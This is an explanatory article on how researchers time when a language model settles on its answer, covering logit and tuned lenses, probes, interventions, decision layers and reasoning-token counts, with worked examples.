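# How the timing of decision formation in language models is measured

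## What does it mean for a language model to settle on an answer?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It replies to a question one small piece of text at a time, and many current models write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers who study decision timing look for the point after which the answer no longer changes, which often comes well before the model states it. Nothing in the text marks this point, so researchers have to define it before they can measure it, and different definitions place it at very different times.

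A simple multiple-choice question illustrates the problem. A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey: (A) 1 hour 25 minutes, (B) 1 hour 35 minutes, (C) 1 hour 45 minutes or (D) 2 hours 35 minutes? The correct answer is B.

### From question to answer

The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the stack as a running sum. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector at the end of the train question can draw on "9:40" and "11:15". A second module then transforms the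 vector at each position separately. Both add their results to what was already there, so after three layers the vector at a given position is

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the starting vector, the a terms come from attention and the m terms from the second module. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, also known as a hidden state.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the model must answer the train question immediately with a single letter, and the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 3, 1 and 0. The powers are about 7.4, 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 31.2. Ignoring all other tokens, the probabilities are 0.24, 0.64, 0.09 and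 0.03. The model "prefers" B only in the sense that B has the highest probability.

Sampling picks one token using these probabilities. The model appends the token to the text and runs again to produce the next one. With plain sampling, it would write B about two times out of three. At a setting called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

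Most language models can write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer, instead of answering such a question in one step. Reasoning models are those that developers have trained to do this at length, often by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check.

### Layers, tokens and seconds

A decision in a language model can be timed by layer depth, which is how far the computation has gone through the model's layers while producing one token, or by token position, which is how far the model has got in the text. Both count steps that have to happen in order. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that each layer depends on the one below it, and that generation consists of one pass over the prompt followed by a sequence of further steps. Each generated token takes exactly one pass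 through the layers, as *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test of models on school examinations, notes in defence of counting tokens. A model with 36 layers that writes 100 tokens therefore runs through those 36 layers 100 times.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) plotted when predictions settled by both layer and token position. They used an answer to a graduate-level science question written by gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 36 layers. At every token, they compared the prediction read from each middle layer with the last layer's prediction. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in shallow layers. Tokens that followed a plus or equals sign settled in deep layers, as did the answer symbol "(D)". After the model first wrote the number 13, which was part of the answer, later occurrences of it settled in gradually shallower layers.

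A model could settle on "(D)" only near its last layers even if it would have answered D when asked at any point in the previous five hundred tokens. Layer depth shows only where the model settles on a single token, so late settling doesn't tell us whether the decision itself came late in the text.

A model can vary how many tokens it generates, but every token passes through the same number of layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the depth of computation within those layers did not depend on a problem's difficulty or on the number of steps it required. If that holds generally, a model that needs more sequential computation has to generate more tokens.

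Seconds are a poor third clock because they vary with the provider, the speed setting and the load, none of which has anything to do with when an answer took shape. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares companies that run the same open model for customers. An average task takes 0.9 minutes at Cerebras, 3.7 at Groq and 11.2 at Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a setting that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its abilities. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* reports that each user's tokens arrive more slowly when more users share a chip. Load can also change the text itself, because servers group requests into batches and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic rounds. Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason why identical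 requests at temperature 0 can return different words.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on the efficiency of model reasoning, calls visible tokens a practical common unit but warns that they do not directly measure computation, elapsed time or reasoning that the provider hides. Still, a token's position does not depend on how fast the machine runs.

### Three things called "the answer"

When a model arrives at an answer depends on which answer is meant. It could be the correct answer, the eventual answer that the model finally gives, right or wrong, or the answer it ranks highest at a given moment, which may be neither of these.

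Here is an invented trace for the train question. It shows the probabilities a researcher would get by stopping the model at each position and requiring it to answer with a letter.

| Token position | Text just written | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing yet) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.40** |
| 20 | From 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour. | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40 | From 10:40 to 11:00 is 30 minutes. | 0.05 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.05 |
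| 60 | Perhaps recount that stretch. | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 80 | No, 30 minutes stands. | 0.02 | 0.10 | **0.85** | 0.03 |
| 100 | Now add the parts together. | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.97** | 0.01 |

At token 120 the model writes that the answer is (C). It has slipped: from 10:40 to 11:00 is 20 minutes.

The same measurements support three different decision times, depending on which answer an analyst looks for. An analyst who looks for the correct answer, B, finds it in the lead at token 20 and dates the decision there. One who looks for the eventual answer, C, finds it in the lead at token 40. One who accepts whatever answer the model currently prefers dates the decision to token 0, when the model prefers D.

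Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, judge whether one sum was larger than another and give its verdict only at the end of a fixed template. The model was right 84.4% of the time. The preference that had stabilised before the verdict always matched the eventual answer, and in eight runs both were wrong. Measuring against the correct answer would have missed or misdated those eight decisions.

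Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, measured commitment against the correct answer in a study of multi-digit addition. The study counts a model as committed only from the point at which its answer is right and stays right. The train trace would never qualify under this definition. By the end of the reasoning, between 40.0% and 84.4% of Dalton's cases qualified, depending on the problem length and on which versions of the model wrote and continued the reasoning. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have settled firmly on a wrong sum.

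### When a preference counts as a decision

The working definition in this field is behavioural. Commitment time is the first point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes, given a stated method of measuring the preference and a stated threshold for its strength. Zhang and colleagues set that threshold as a minimum margin between the answers, while Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, require only that the top choice stay the same.

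In the train trace, commitment comes at token 80 if any preference for C counts, and at token 100 if C must have a probability of at least 0.9. Answer onset, the first token at which a reader or a parser (a program that extracts the answer) can tell the answer from the text, comes at token 120. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to answer onset, so it is 40 or 20 depending on the threshold. Commitment time can be identified only after the run has finished. At token 80, an observer could not have known that the preference would stop changing, because C had already been preferred once and then overtaken.

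An early leaning differs from a commitment because it can still lose its lead to another answer. Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b steer through a small grid of walls, a key and a door, and checked its preferred move repeatedly as it reasoned. The preference switched six times on average before it stopped changing. Dalton found that models could often give the correct sum straight after the question but lost it once the written working began. By the halfway point, at most 18.8% of cases in any group were stably correct.

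A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from activations. It can succeed at a position where the model, if made to answer, would give a different letter, so its success doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer. For example, if a model makes the same 10-minute slip on nearly every question that crosses an hour, a classifier could predict C from the wording of the question, before the model has computed anything. In *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying what models represent before they choose, Sion (2026) treats this kind of reconstruction from the prompt as a rival explanation that a study has to rule out. Sion also cautions that "pre-output" describes when a researcher recorded the activations, and that the model may already have committed by then.

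An activation can also carry the answer perfectly but play no causal part in producing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely represented from information that later computation uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the sum of all three, and a third holds the last number alone. The output copies only the full sum. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. The 5 can be read without error, but overwriting it with 500 leaves the output at 9.

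*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can recover and what affects the prediction, in image models that count objects. Replacing activations in the middle layers flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from certain activations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction.

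The available methods measure different parts of this process. The logit lens applies the model's output step to a middle layer's activation to get token scores, so researchers can track a preference through the layers. Counting reasoning tokens measures only the length of the reasoning. Forced answering stops the reasoning at a chosen point and makes the model answer immediately, as in the train trace. Probes show what a separate classifier can predict from the model's activations. Only interventions test cause directly, because researchers change an activation or part of the text and check whether the answer changes. One example is activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction.

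### Why the timing matters

People read a chain of thought to see how a model reached its answer. If the answer was already stable a third of the way through, the rest may not show how the model reached it. Okcu and colleagues found that the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues stress that a stable preference does not make the later text useless or dishonest. The model may be checking its answer, and a successful check leaves the answer unchanged.

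The other reason is to save computation. If half the reasoning follows commitment, a system that could detect commitment as it happened could stop there and skip the rest. But the definition of commitment relies on hindsight. Zhang and colleagues found that simple stopping rules can halt too early, although rules calibrated in advance could work on controlled tasks. Chen and colleagues saved computation without identifying when the model committed. They started several answers to each question, used layer depth in a short opening stretch of each to judge which were unpromising, and abandoned those. This matched or beat an ordinary majority vote with roughly half the computation.

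Users of early stopping sometimes want a different answer from the one the model would eventually give. In the train example, stopping the model at token 20 would have saved 100 tokens and returned the correct answer, B, instead of the C that the full reasoning returned.

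## At which layer does the answer take shape?

A model runs through its layers once for each token it produces, so researchers who want to time an answer by layer usually make the answer one token long. They give the model a multiple-choice question, allow no written reasoning, and track the single pass that produces the letter. The eventual answer tends to become the top-ranked option between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the layers. The exact layer depends heavily on the method researchers use to read the model's intermediate state, and it is better evidence of when the model selects a letter than of when it works out the answer.

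### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the running sum that the layers build up. Let h be the activation after some middle layer, and u the total of everything the later layers will add to it. The model's final scores are

scores = W · norm(h + u)

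where norm is a normalisation step that rescales the activation, and W is the output matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens sets u to zero, as though the middle layer were the last:

lens scores = W · norm(h)

Suppose a model has to answer the train question immediately, and its activations contain two numbers instead of thousands. After a middle layer, the activation at the last position is (1, 7). A common form of normalisation divides each number by the root mean square of all the numbers. The squares are 1 and 49, their mean is 25 and the square root of that mean is 5, so the result is (0.2, 1.4). To score an option, the model multiplies these numbers by the matching numbers in the option's row and adds the results. For B, whose row is (2, 1), the score is 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8. The later layers add (6, −6), so the last activation is (7, 1).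 This normalises to (1.4, 0.2).

| Option | Row of the output matrix | Score at the middle layer | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| B | (2, 1) | 1.8 | **3.0** |
| C | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| D | (−0.5, 3.5) | **4.8** | 0.0 |

B, the eventual answer, ranks fourth at the middle layer and first at the final layer. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows where B overtakes the others.

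The method dates from 2020. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction as depth increased. This pattern was less consistent in later models.

### Why early layers are easy to misread

Setting u to zero is convenient but arbitrary. If the later layers add nearly the same vector for every question, the output step relies on that vector, but the lens omits it. The way information is arranged also changes from layer to layer, so a direction that stands for "B" at the last layer may stand for something else at the fifth.

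Belrose and colleagues found both problems in practice. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the word the model had just read. The lens was also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. On a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, this bias was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the final outputs of a small model and a much larger one from the same family differed by 0.0068 bits. A researcher who finds B ahead of C at an early layer may therefore be seeing only the lens's bias towards the letter B.

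The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens scores = W · norm(Ah + b)

The matrix A rearranges the activation into the form the last layer uses, and the vector b stands in for the average of the missing updates. Training adjusts A and b until the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible over a large sample of text. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, training doesn't push the correction to learn facts that the model lacks. The correction removed most of the bias and made the scores much better predictors of the final output.

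With that improvement, the tuned lens can find preferences that the logit lens misses, but it can also show a preference too soon. Barez and colleagues point out that a correction trained to reproduce the final output can obscure the steps in between, and that the tuned lens skips more intermediate computation than the logit lens does. For instance, if the answer to questions about train times is nearly always B, the correction could learn to turn "train times" into "B" several layers before the model does.

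*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to decode an activation. The method copies an activation from the original prompt into a second prompt, where it replaces the activation of one token. For reading next-token predictions, the second prompt is a series of repetitions, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the copied activation replaces that of the question mark. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model tends to continue with whatever word the activation stands for. The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases in which the activation goes straight to the last layer, unchanged in the logit lens and after a learned correction in the tuned lens.

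This method estimated the final prediction better than either lens from about layer 10 upwards in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It can also show gradual changes in early layers. As one model processed the last word of "Alexander the Great", successive layers yielded descriptions of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and only later of Alexander.

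The second prompt doesn't include the original text, so the model can't draw any more information from the question. But the layers after the patch still compute, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that they can add information. A correct reading from layer 10 therefore shows that the model can get the answer from that activation with further computation, but not that it had already done so by layer 10. In a separate experiment on factual questions that took two steps, patching produced the right answer 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for ordinary generation, so the procedure can evidently bring out answers that the model would not have given by itself. Barez and colleagues add that a transplanted activation may put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, which can distort the reading.

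A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, has not solved the problem of early layers either. For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calculates how a small change in the activation would affect the model's output at that position and all later ones, averages the effect over a thousand prompts, and uses the average in place of the remaining layers. The readings list words that the model is disposed to write at some point, so a letter could appear there without being the answer to the current question. The readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just show the next token.

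### The hard decision layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the plain logit lens to look for a layer at which models commit to an answer letter. They tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining several facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge). For each model and set, they drew 100 four-option questions. They prompted for the letter alone and ended the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the next token would be the answer.

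For every question they noted which letter came first at the last layer, then looked up that letter's rank among the four options at each earlier layer. They averaged these ranks over the questions. The hard decision layer is the one at which the eventual answer's average rank improves most steeply over the layer before. (The paper's printed formula has a sign problem: it picks the largest rise in the rank number, which would be the steepest decline, since first place is rank 1. The text and results follow the definition in words.)

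These are the results for CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it on | Accuracy at the last layer | Eventual answer's average rank at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.73 |

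Qwen's accuracy rises from 0.26, about what guessing would give, to 0.87 at layer 25, and does not improve over the remaining eleven layers. The eventual answer's average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that it already ranked first on 99 of them.

The position was also fairly stable. Qwen's layer was 25 and Mistral's 20 on all four sets. Llama's was 18 on three sets but 23 on SuperGPQA, and Granite's varied only between 32 and 33. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Qwen and Llama further training on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each set, and the layer stayed the same in every comparison except Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from 23 to 18. Offering three or five options instead of four did not change the layer in either model.

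Larger models also reached this layer at a shallower relative depth, from 80% of the way through the stack in the smallest to 56% in the largest. But the comparison covers only four models, each from a different developer, so the pattern could easily have a cause other than size.

### Selecting a letter or solving the problem

These results show that something changes sharply at one layer in Qwen, but they are weaker evidence that all four models commit to an answer at a fixed layer.

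One reason is that a search for the largest jump always finds one. If the average rank improved by 0.10 at every layer but by 0.11 at layer 18, the method would report layer 18, although nothing unusual had happened there. The jumps in the table are much bigger than that, but some of those outside it are modest. For Llama on SuperGPQA, the average rank improved from 2.11 to 1.58 at the reported layer, and accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.41 before falling to 0.32 at the last layer. With 100 questions, accuracies in this range have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

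Averaging can also hide what happens on individual questions. If the eventual answer jumps from third place to first at layer 12 on half of the questions, and from fourth to first at layer 25 on the other half, the average rank improves by 1.0 at layer 12 and by 1.5 at layer 25. The method then reports layer 25, although half of the answers had already been in first place for thirteen layers.

The published averages show that in some models many answers were still unsettled at the reported layer. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual answer's average rank at Llama's layer 18 was 1.97. Since a letter can rank no lower than fourth, at least 33 of the 100 questions must have had another letter ranked first at that layer, and the top letter changed later. The study also proposes that developers could remove the layers above this point without losing accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. That would work for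 Qwen on CommonsenseQA, but Llama's accuracy would drop from 0.80 to roughly 0.63.

At the jump, the model might be working out which option is right, or it might already have that information and be converting it into a letter. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ran an experiment that helps to separate these possibilities. They presented the same QASC questions with the same options, but labelled the options A to D, 1 to 4, or i to iv.

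| Model and labels | Accuracy before the layer | Accuracy from it on | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, letters | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, Arabic numerals | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, Roman numerals | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama, letters | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Arabic numerals | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Llama, Roman numerals | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

When the answer options were labeled with Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's final accuracy was at least as high, but much more of the improvement came after layer 25. The questions were no harder, so the difference must come from how the model handles the labels. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Roman numerals may be rarer than letters as option labels in training data.

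Llama's results point the same way. Before layer 18, its accuracy was close to guessing with letters but above 0.4 with either kind of numeral. Some information about the right option was apparently available by then, but the lens could detect it only when the labels were numerals. An accuracy of 0.25 for letters at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the model has not begun to solve the problem. The lens checks only the exact label tokens, and the study notes that a middle layer might favour "b" or "second" where the last layer favours "B".

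A small test on written solutions to mathematical word problems also suggests that layer 25 has a more general role in Qwen. At the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens the model wrote, its top choice settled at around the same layer. If Qwen generally turns its internal state into a next token at layer 25, letters would appear there whether or not the reasoning behind them finished earlier. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves favour the view that models reserve later layers for choosing among the available options.

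### Early guesses and later revisions

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe the whole pass through the layers as guessing followed by refinement. They applied the tuned lens to four older open models as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English text, such as "the" and punctuation marks, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced roughly 80% of these common-token guesses and almost all of its early guesses at rarer words.

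The lens itself could have produced this pattern. When an activation contains little information the lens can use, the lens best matches the final output by predicting common words. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by training a new tuned lens in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its normal weight. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, which suggests that the activations themselves favour common words. But with the plain logit lens, rare words dominated the early layers. Gupta and colleagues say this happened because the logit lens cannot decode those layers. An account of the first few layers therefore depends heavily on the choice of lens.

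For multiple-choice questions, they found two phases. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options rose together in the ranking above all other tokens. In the second half, the model chose among them. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept changing through these later layers, with some bias towards A in the middle. When the task was to label a review as positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

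This is hard to reconcile with a single abrupt decision. However, the two studies used different models and lenses, and Gupta and colleagues gave their models four worked examples before each question. Part of the conflict may also come from differing definitions. The steepest improvement in rank can coincide with the end of the first phase, when the correct kind of label reaches the top, with the choice between labels coming later.

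Gupta and colleagues checked the two phases without a lens. They took the activation from a positive-or-negative question and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. In three of the models, the switch came at about the layer the tuned lens had predicted. In Llama3-8B the prediction was off, partly because the lens ranked lower-case letters and the word "neutral" among the top tokens.

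This intervention is stronger evidence than a reading alone, but it shows only when the model has fixed the set of possible labels. It can already be determined that the model will write a letter from A to D before a particular letter has been selected.

When an answer spans several tokens, the measured layer depends on which token is tracked. For three-token facts such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The first token largely determines the other two, so averaging over all three would place the answer several layers too early.

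### Three onsets for one decision

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, measured the same kind of decision in several ways within one model. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small 24-layer model, questions with two documents that contradicted each other. In one example, the first document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict, and the researchers looked for the layer at which it had chosen between them.

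On 30 questions, they compared three signs of a preference:

| Readout | Median layer of onset |
|---|---|
| Logit lens: difference between the scores of the two answers' first tokens | 4.5 |
| Output of a small set of neurons that predicts which document the model follows | 11 |
| Contribution of attention alone | 15 |

The earliest and latest medians are more than ten layers apart in a model with only 24. Assefa and Cho conclude that the preference between the two tokens exists first, and that the neurons reflect a commitment that forms in later layers. That is possible, but layer 4.5 is in the first fifth of the model, where the logit lens is least reliable. One of the two tokens will nearly always score higher, even when the scores are noise or the lens consistently favours one token. The neurons' onset at layer 11 may partly reflect their location, since most of the neurons that the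 researchers identified as predictive are in layers 11 to 14.

Assefa and Cho used a separate measurement and got yet another layer. They averaged the activations from cases in which the model followed the first document, did the same for the second, and used the difference between the averages as a scale. On new questions, the scale worked best at layer 13, where it put a pair of cases, one of each kind, in the right order more than 99% of the time. Pushing the activations along the scale changed which document the model answered from in some cases. The 99% accuracy was measured on the tokens in which the model was giving its answer. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

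## What does the number of reasoning tokens measure?

The simplest measure of how long a decision took is the number of tokens in the chain of thought. A model has nearly always settled on its answer by the end of its reasoning, so the count sets an upper limit on commitment time, but the model can commit at any point before then.

### Counting the tokens

With an open model, a researcher can count the tokens between the markers that open and close the reasoning. Providers of closed models often hide the full reasoning, so researchers depend on the token count that the provider sends with each reply. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists separate fields for this count in OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Some studies count more than the reasoning. *OckBench* (2025), a test of reasoning efficiency, includes the final answer because cost and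 waiting time depend on the whole output.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* equates 100 tokens with about 75 English words but notes that the division varies by model. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) had to convert the number of hidden reasoning tokens in OpenAI's o1-mini into tokens of Qwen2.5, an open model. It multiplied that number by the ratio of the two models' token counts for the visible summary. If a summary has 200 tokens in o1-mini's system and 220 in Qwen2.5's, 1,000 hidden tokens become 1,100. This is accurate only if the ratio is the same for the hidden reasoning.

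The reasoning token counts that providers report can be wrong. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, by Nous Research, found that some providers reported more reasoning tokens than the whole reply contained, and that the counts for Claude models covered only the version of the reasoning shown to users. A reported zero may not mean that a model did no reasoning. In *AI4Fire* (2026), a test of models on wildfire tasks, the reported count for Claude models was zero, but the paper warns that reasoning may still have been on. In *o3-mini not returning reasoning tokens*, a post on a Microsoft forum, tomdicarlo (2026) reported that OpenAI's o3-mini returned a zero at every effort setting, although the total output grew as the setting rose.

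Some counts look rounded. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, the reported count for o4-mini is exactly 192 reasoning tokens both for a request to say hello world and for a short poem. A sample o3-mini reply in Cloudflare's documentation shows 512. Both numbers are multiples of 64, so OpenAI may report reasoning tokens in blocks of that size, but three examples are too few to establish this. Such rounding would hardly matter for a reply with 10,000 reasoning tokens, but for the train question it could hide the difference between 70 tokens and 120.

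A count can also reflect a token limit rather than where the model would have stopped. Another reply in the forum thread used all 1,100 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and contained no answer. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on reasoning in a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit before completing the answer.

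### Two traces of the same length

Even an exact count combines several kinds of text. Here are two invented traces, each of 1,000 tokens:

| Part of the trace | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | 50 | 150 |
| Working until the preferred answer stops changing | 150 | 750 |
| Checking the answer | 550 | 40 |
| Repeating the argument in other words | 200 | 0 |
| Formatting the result | 50 | 60 |
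| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| **Commitment time** | **200** | **900** |

If the answer follows immediately after the reasoning, the lead is 800 tokens in trace 1 and 100 in trace 2, but the total number of reasoning tokens does not distinguish the two traces.

Some of the length of a model's reasoning comes from habits of phrasing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the scores of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" so that a model would rarely write them. Responses to mathematics problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little change in accuracy. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) capped the reasoning at various lengths and found that accuracy on two sets of easier mathematics problems stopped rising at 256 tokens. On problems from a harder competition, many runs never converged on an answer,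 so their token counts can't measure how long the model took to commit to one.

### Length, difficulty and accuracy

In some settings, token counts rise with the amount of reasoning a problem needs. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved problems that, according to the paper's theory, need more reasoning as the input grows, such as finding which of two symbols is in the majority. Its token count rose in proportion to the size of the input. On easy tasks such as finding the largest item, longer inputs did not lead to more reasoning. Token counts can also track how difficult a task is for people. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, found that six models reasoned for longer on the kinds of moderation decisions that took people more time.

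When a model fails, it can use fewer tokens on harder problems. On failed attempts in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's average output fell from 79,100 tokens on the easiest problems to 54,800 on the hardest. The paper's simplest explanation is that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard.

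Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested whether the length of a model's reasoning follows the amount of work a problem requires, using problems for which they knew that amount exactly. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of the steps that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, takes to solve it. The length of the model's reasoning roughly followed the length of the A* record on new mazes of the same type, but not on some other types. On empty grids, which should have been the easiest problems, the model found a valid route in only 5 of 100 and sometimes kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens.

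Palod and colleagues conclude that the number of reasoning tokens reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires. Their experiment shows that this can happen. But their model learned by imitating written records, and its longest traces came from problems it could not solve, so the result may not apply to models rewarded for correct answers.

Answers also tend to be less accurate when the reasoning is longer. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI models 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With difficulty and topic held constant, each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini and 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort. Ballon and colleagues leave open whether the extra text introduces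 errors or models write more when they can't find the answer.

The meaning of a reasoning token count depends on whether the comparison is between different questions or between attempts at the same question. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) found that harder questions needed more reasoning, but that shorter attempts at the same question were preferable. A long trace can therefore indicate a hard question or an attempt that has gone wrong.

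### The shortest sufficient reasoning

One way to exclude excess reasoning is to count only the reasoning that a correct answer requires. The crudest version is to run the model several times and take the length of the shortest correct attempt. This minimum still includes any checking and repetition in that attempt. It can also fall but not rise as a researcher adds attempts, so a minimum from 5 runs is not comparable with one from 50.

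Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, instead look inside a single attempt. They split the reasoning into steps at line breaks, make the model answer after each step, and define a question's difficulty for that model as

difficulty = the smallest number of steps after which the forced answer is correct

They count steps because token counts are more sensitive to formatting and verbosity, although the same definition works with tokens. A question the model can answer with no reasoning has a difficulty of zero. Among the questions a model can solve at some point, accuracy without reasoning is therefore the share with a difficulty of zero.

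For Qwen3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that accuracy was 37.0%. With full reasoning, which averaged 125.5 steps, it was 55.8%. Stopping each attempt at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy to 77.9% and cut the average to 28.9 steps. Stopping this way requires having the correct answer in advance, so no real system could do it.

A model can reach the correct answer and later change to a wrong one. The train question from the first section would have a difficulty of 20 tokens, even though the model later settled on C, a wrong answer. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking, and it occurred in 22.1% of Qwen3's attempts on GPQA.

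Some of those early correct answers must be luck. At token 20, the model in the train example has worked out only that one hour has passed, which can't justify choosing 1 hour 35 minutes. A method that checks a four-option question after every step has many chances to catch a correct guess. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more such cases in multiple-choice questions than in open ones, but in models that work with images they found fewer, 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for open ones. This is good evidence that guessing doesn't explain the whole effect, but it doesn't show how much of the GPQA figure is due to guessing.

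### Effort settings and matched horizons

Many models have an effort setting that changes how much they reason, but its levels are not standardized across models. According to its documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software converts "low" into a budget of 4,096 tokens for Gemini 2.5, and "high" into 16,000. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no target length at any level. Ballon and colleagues found that o3-mini at high effort used at least twice as many tokens as at medium on all questions, including those it could already solve, and gained about 4 percentage points in accuracy.

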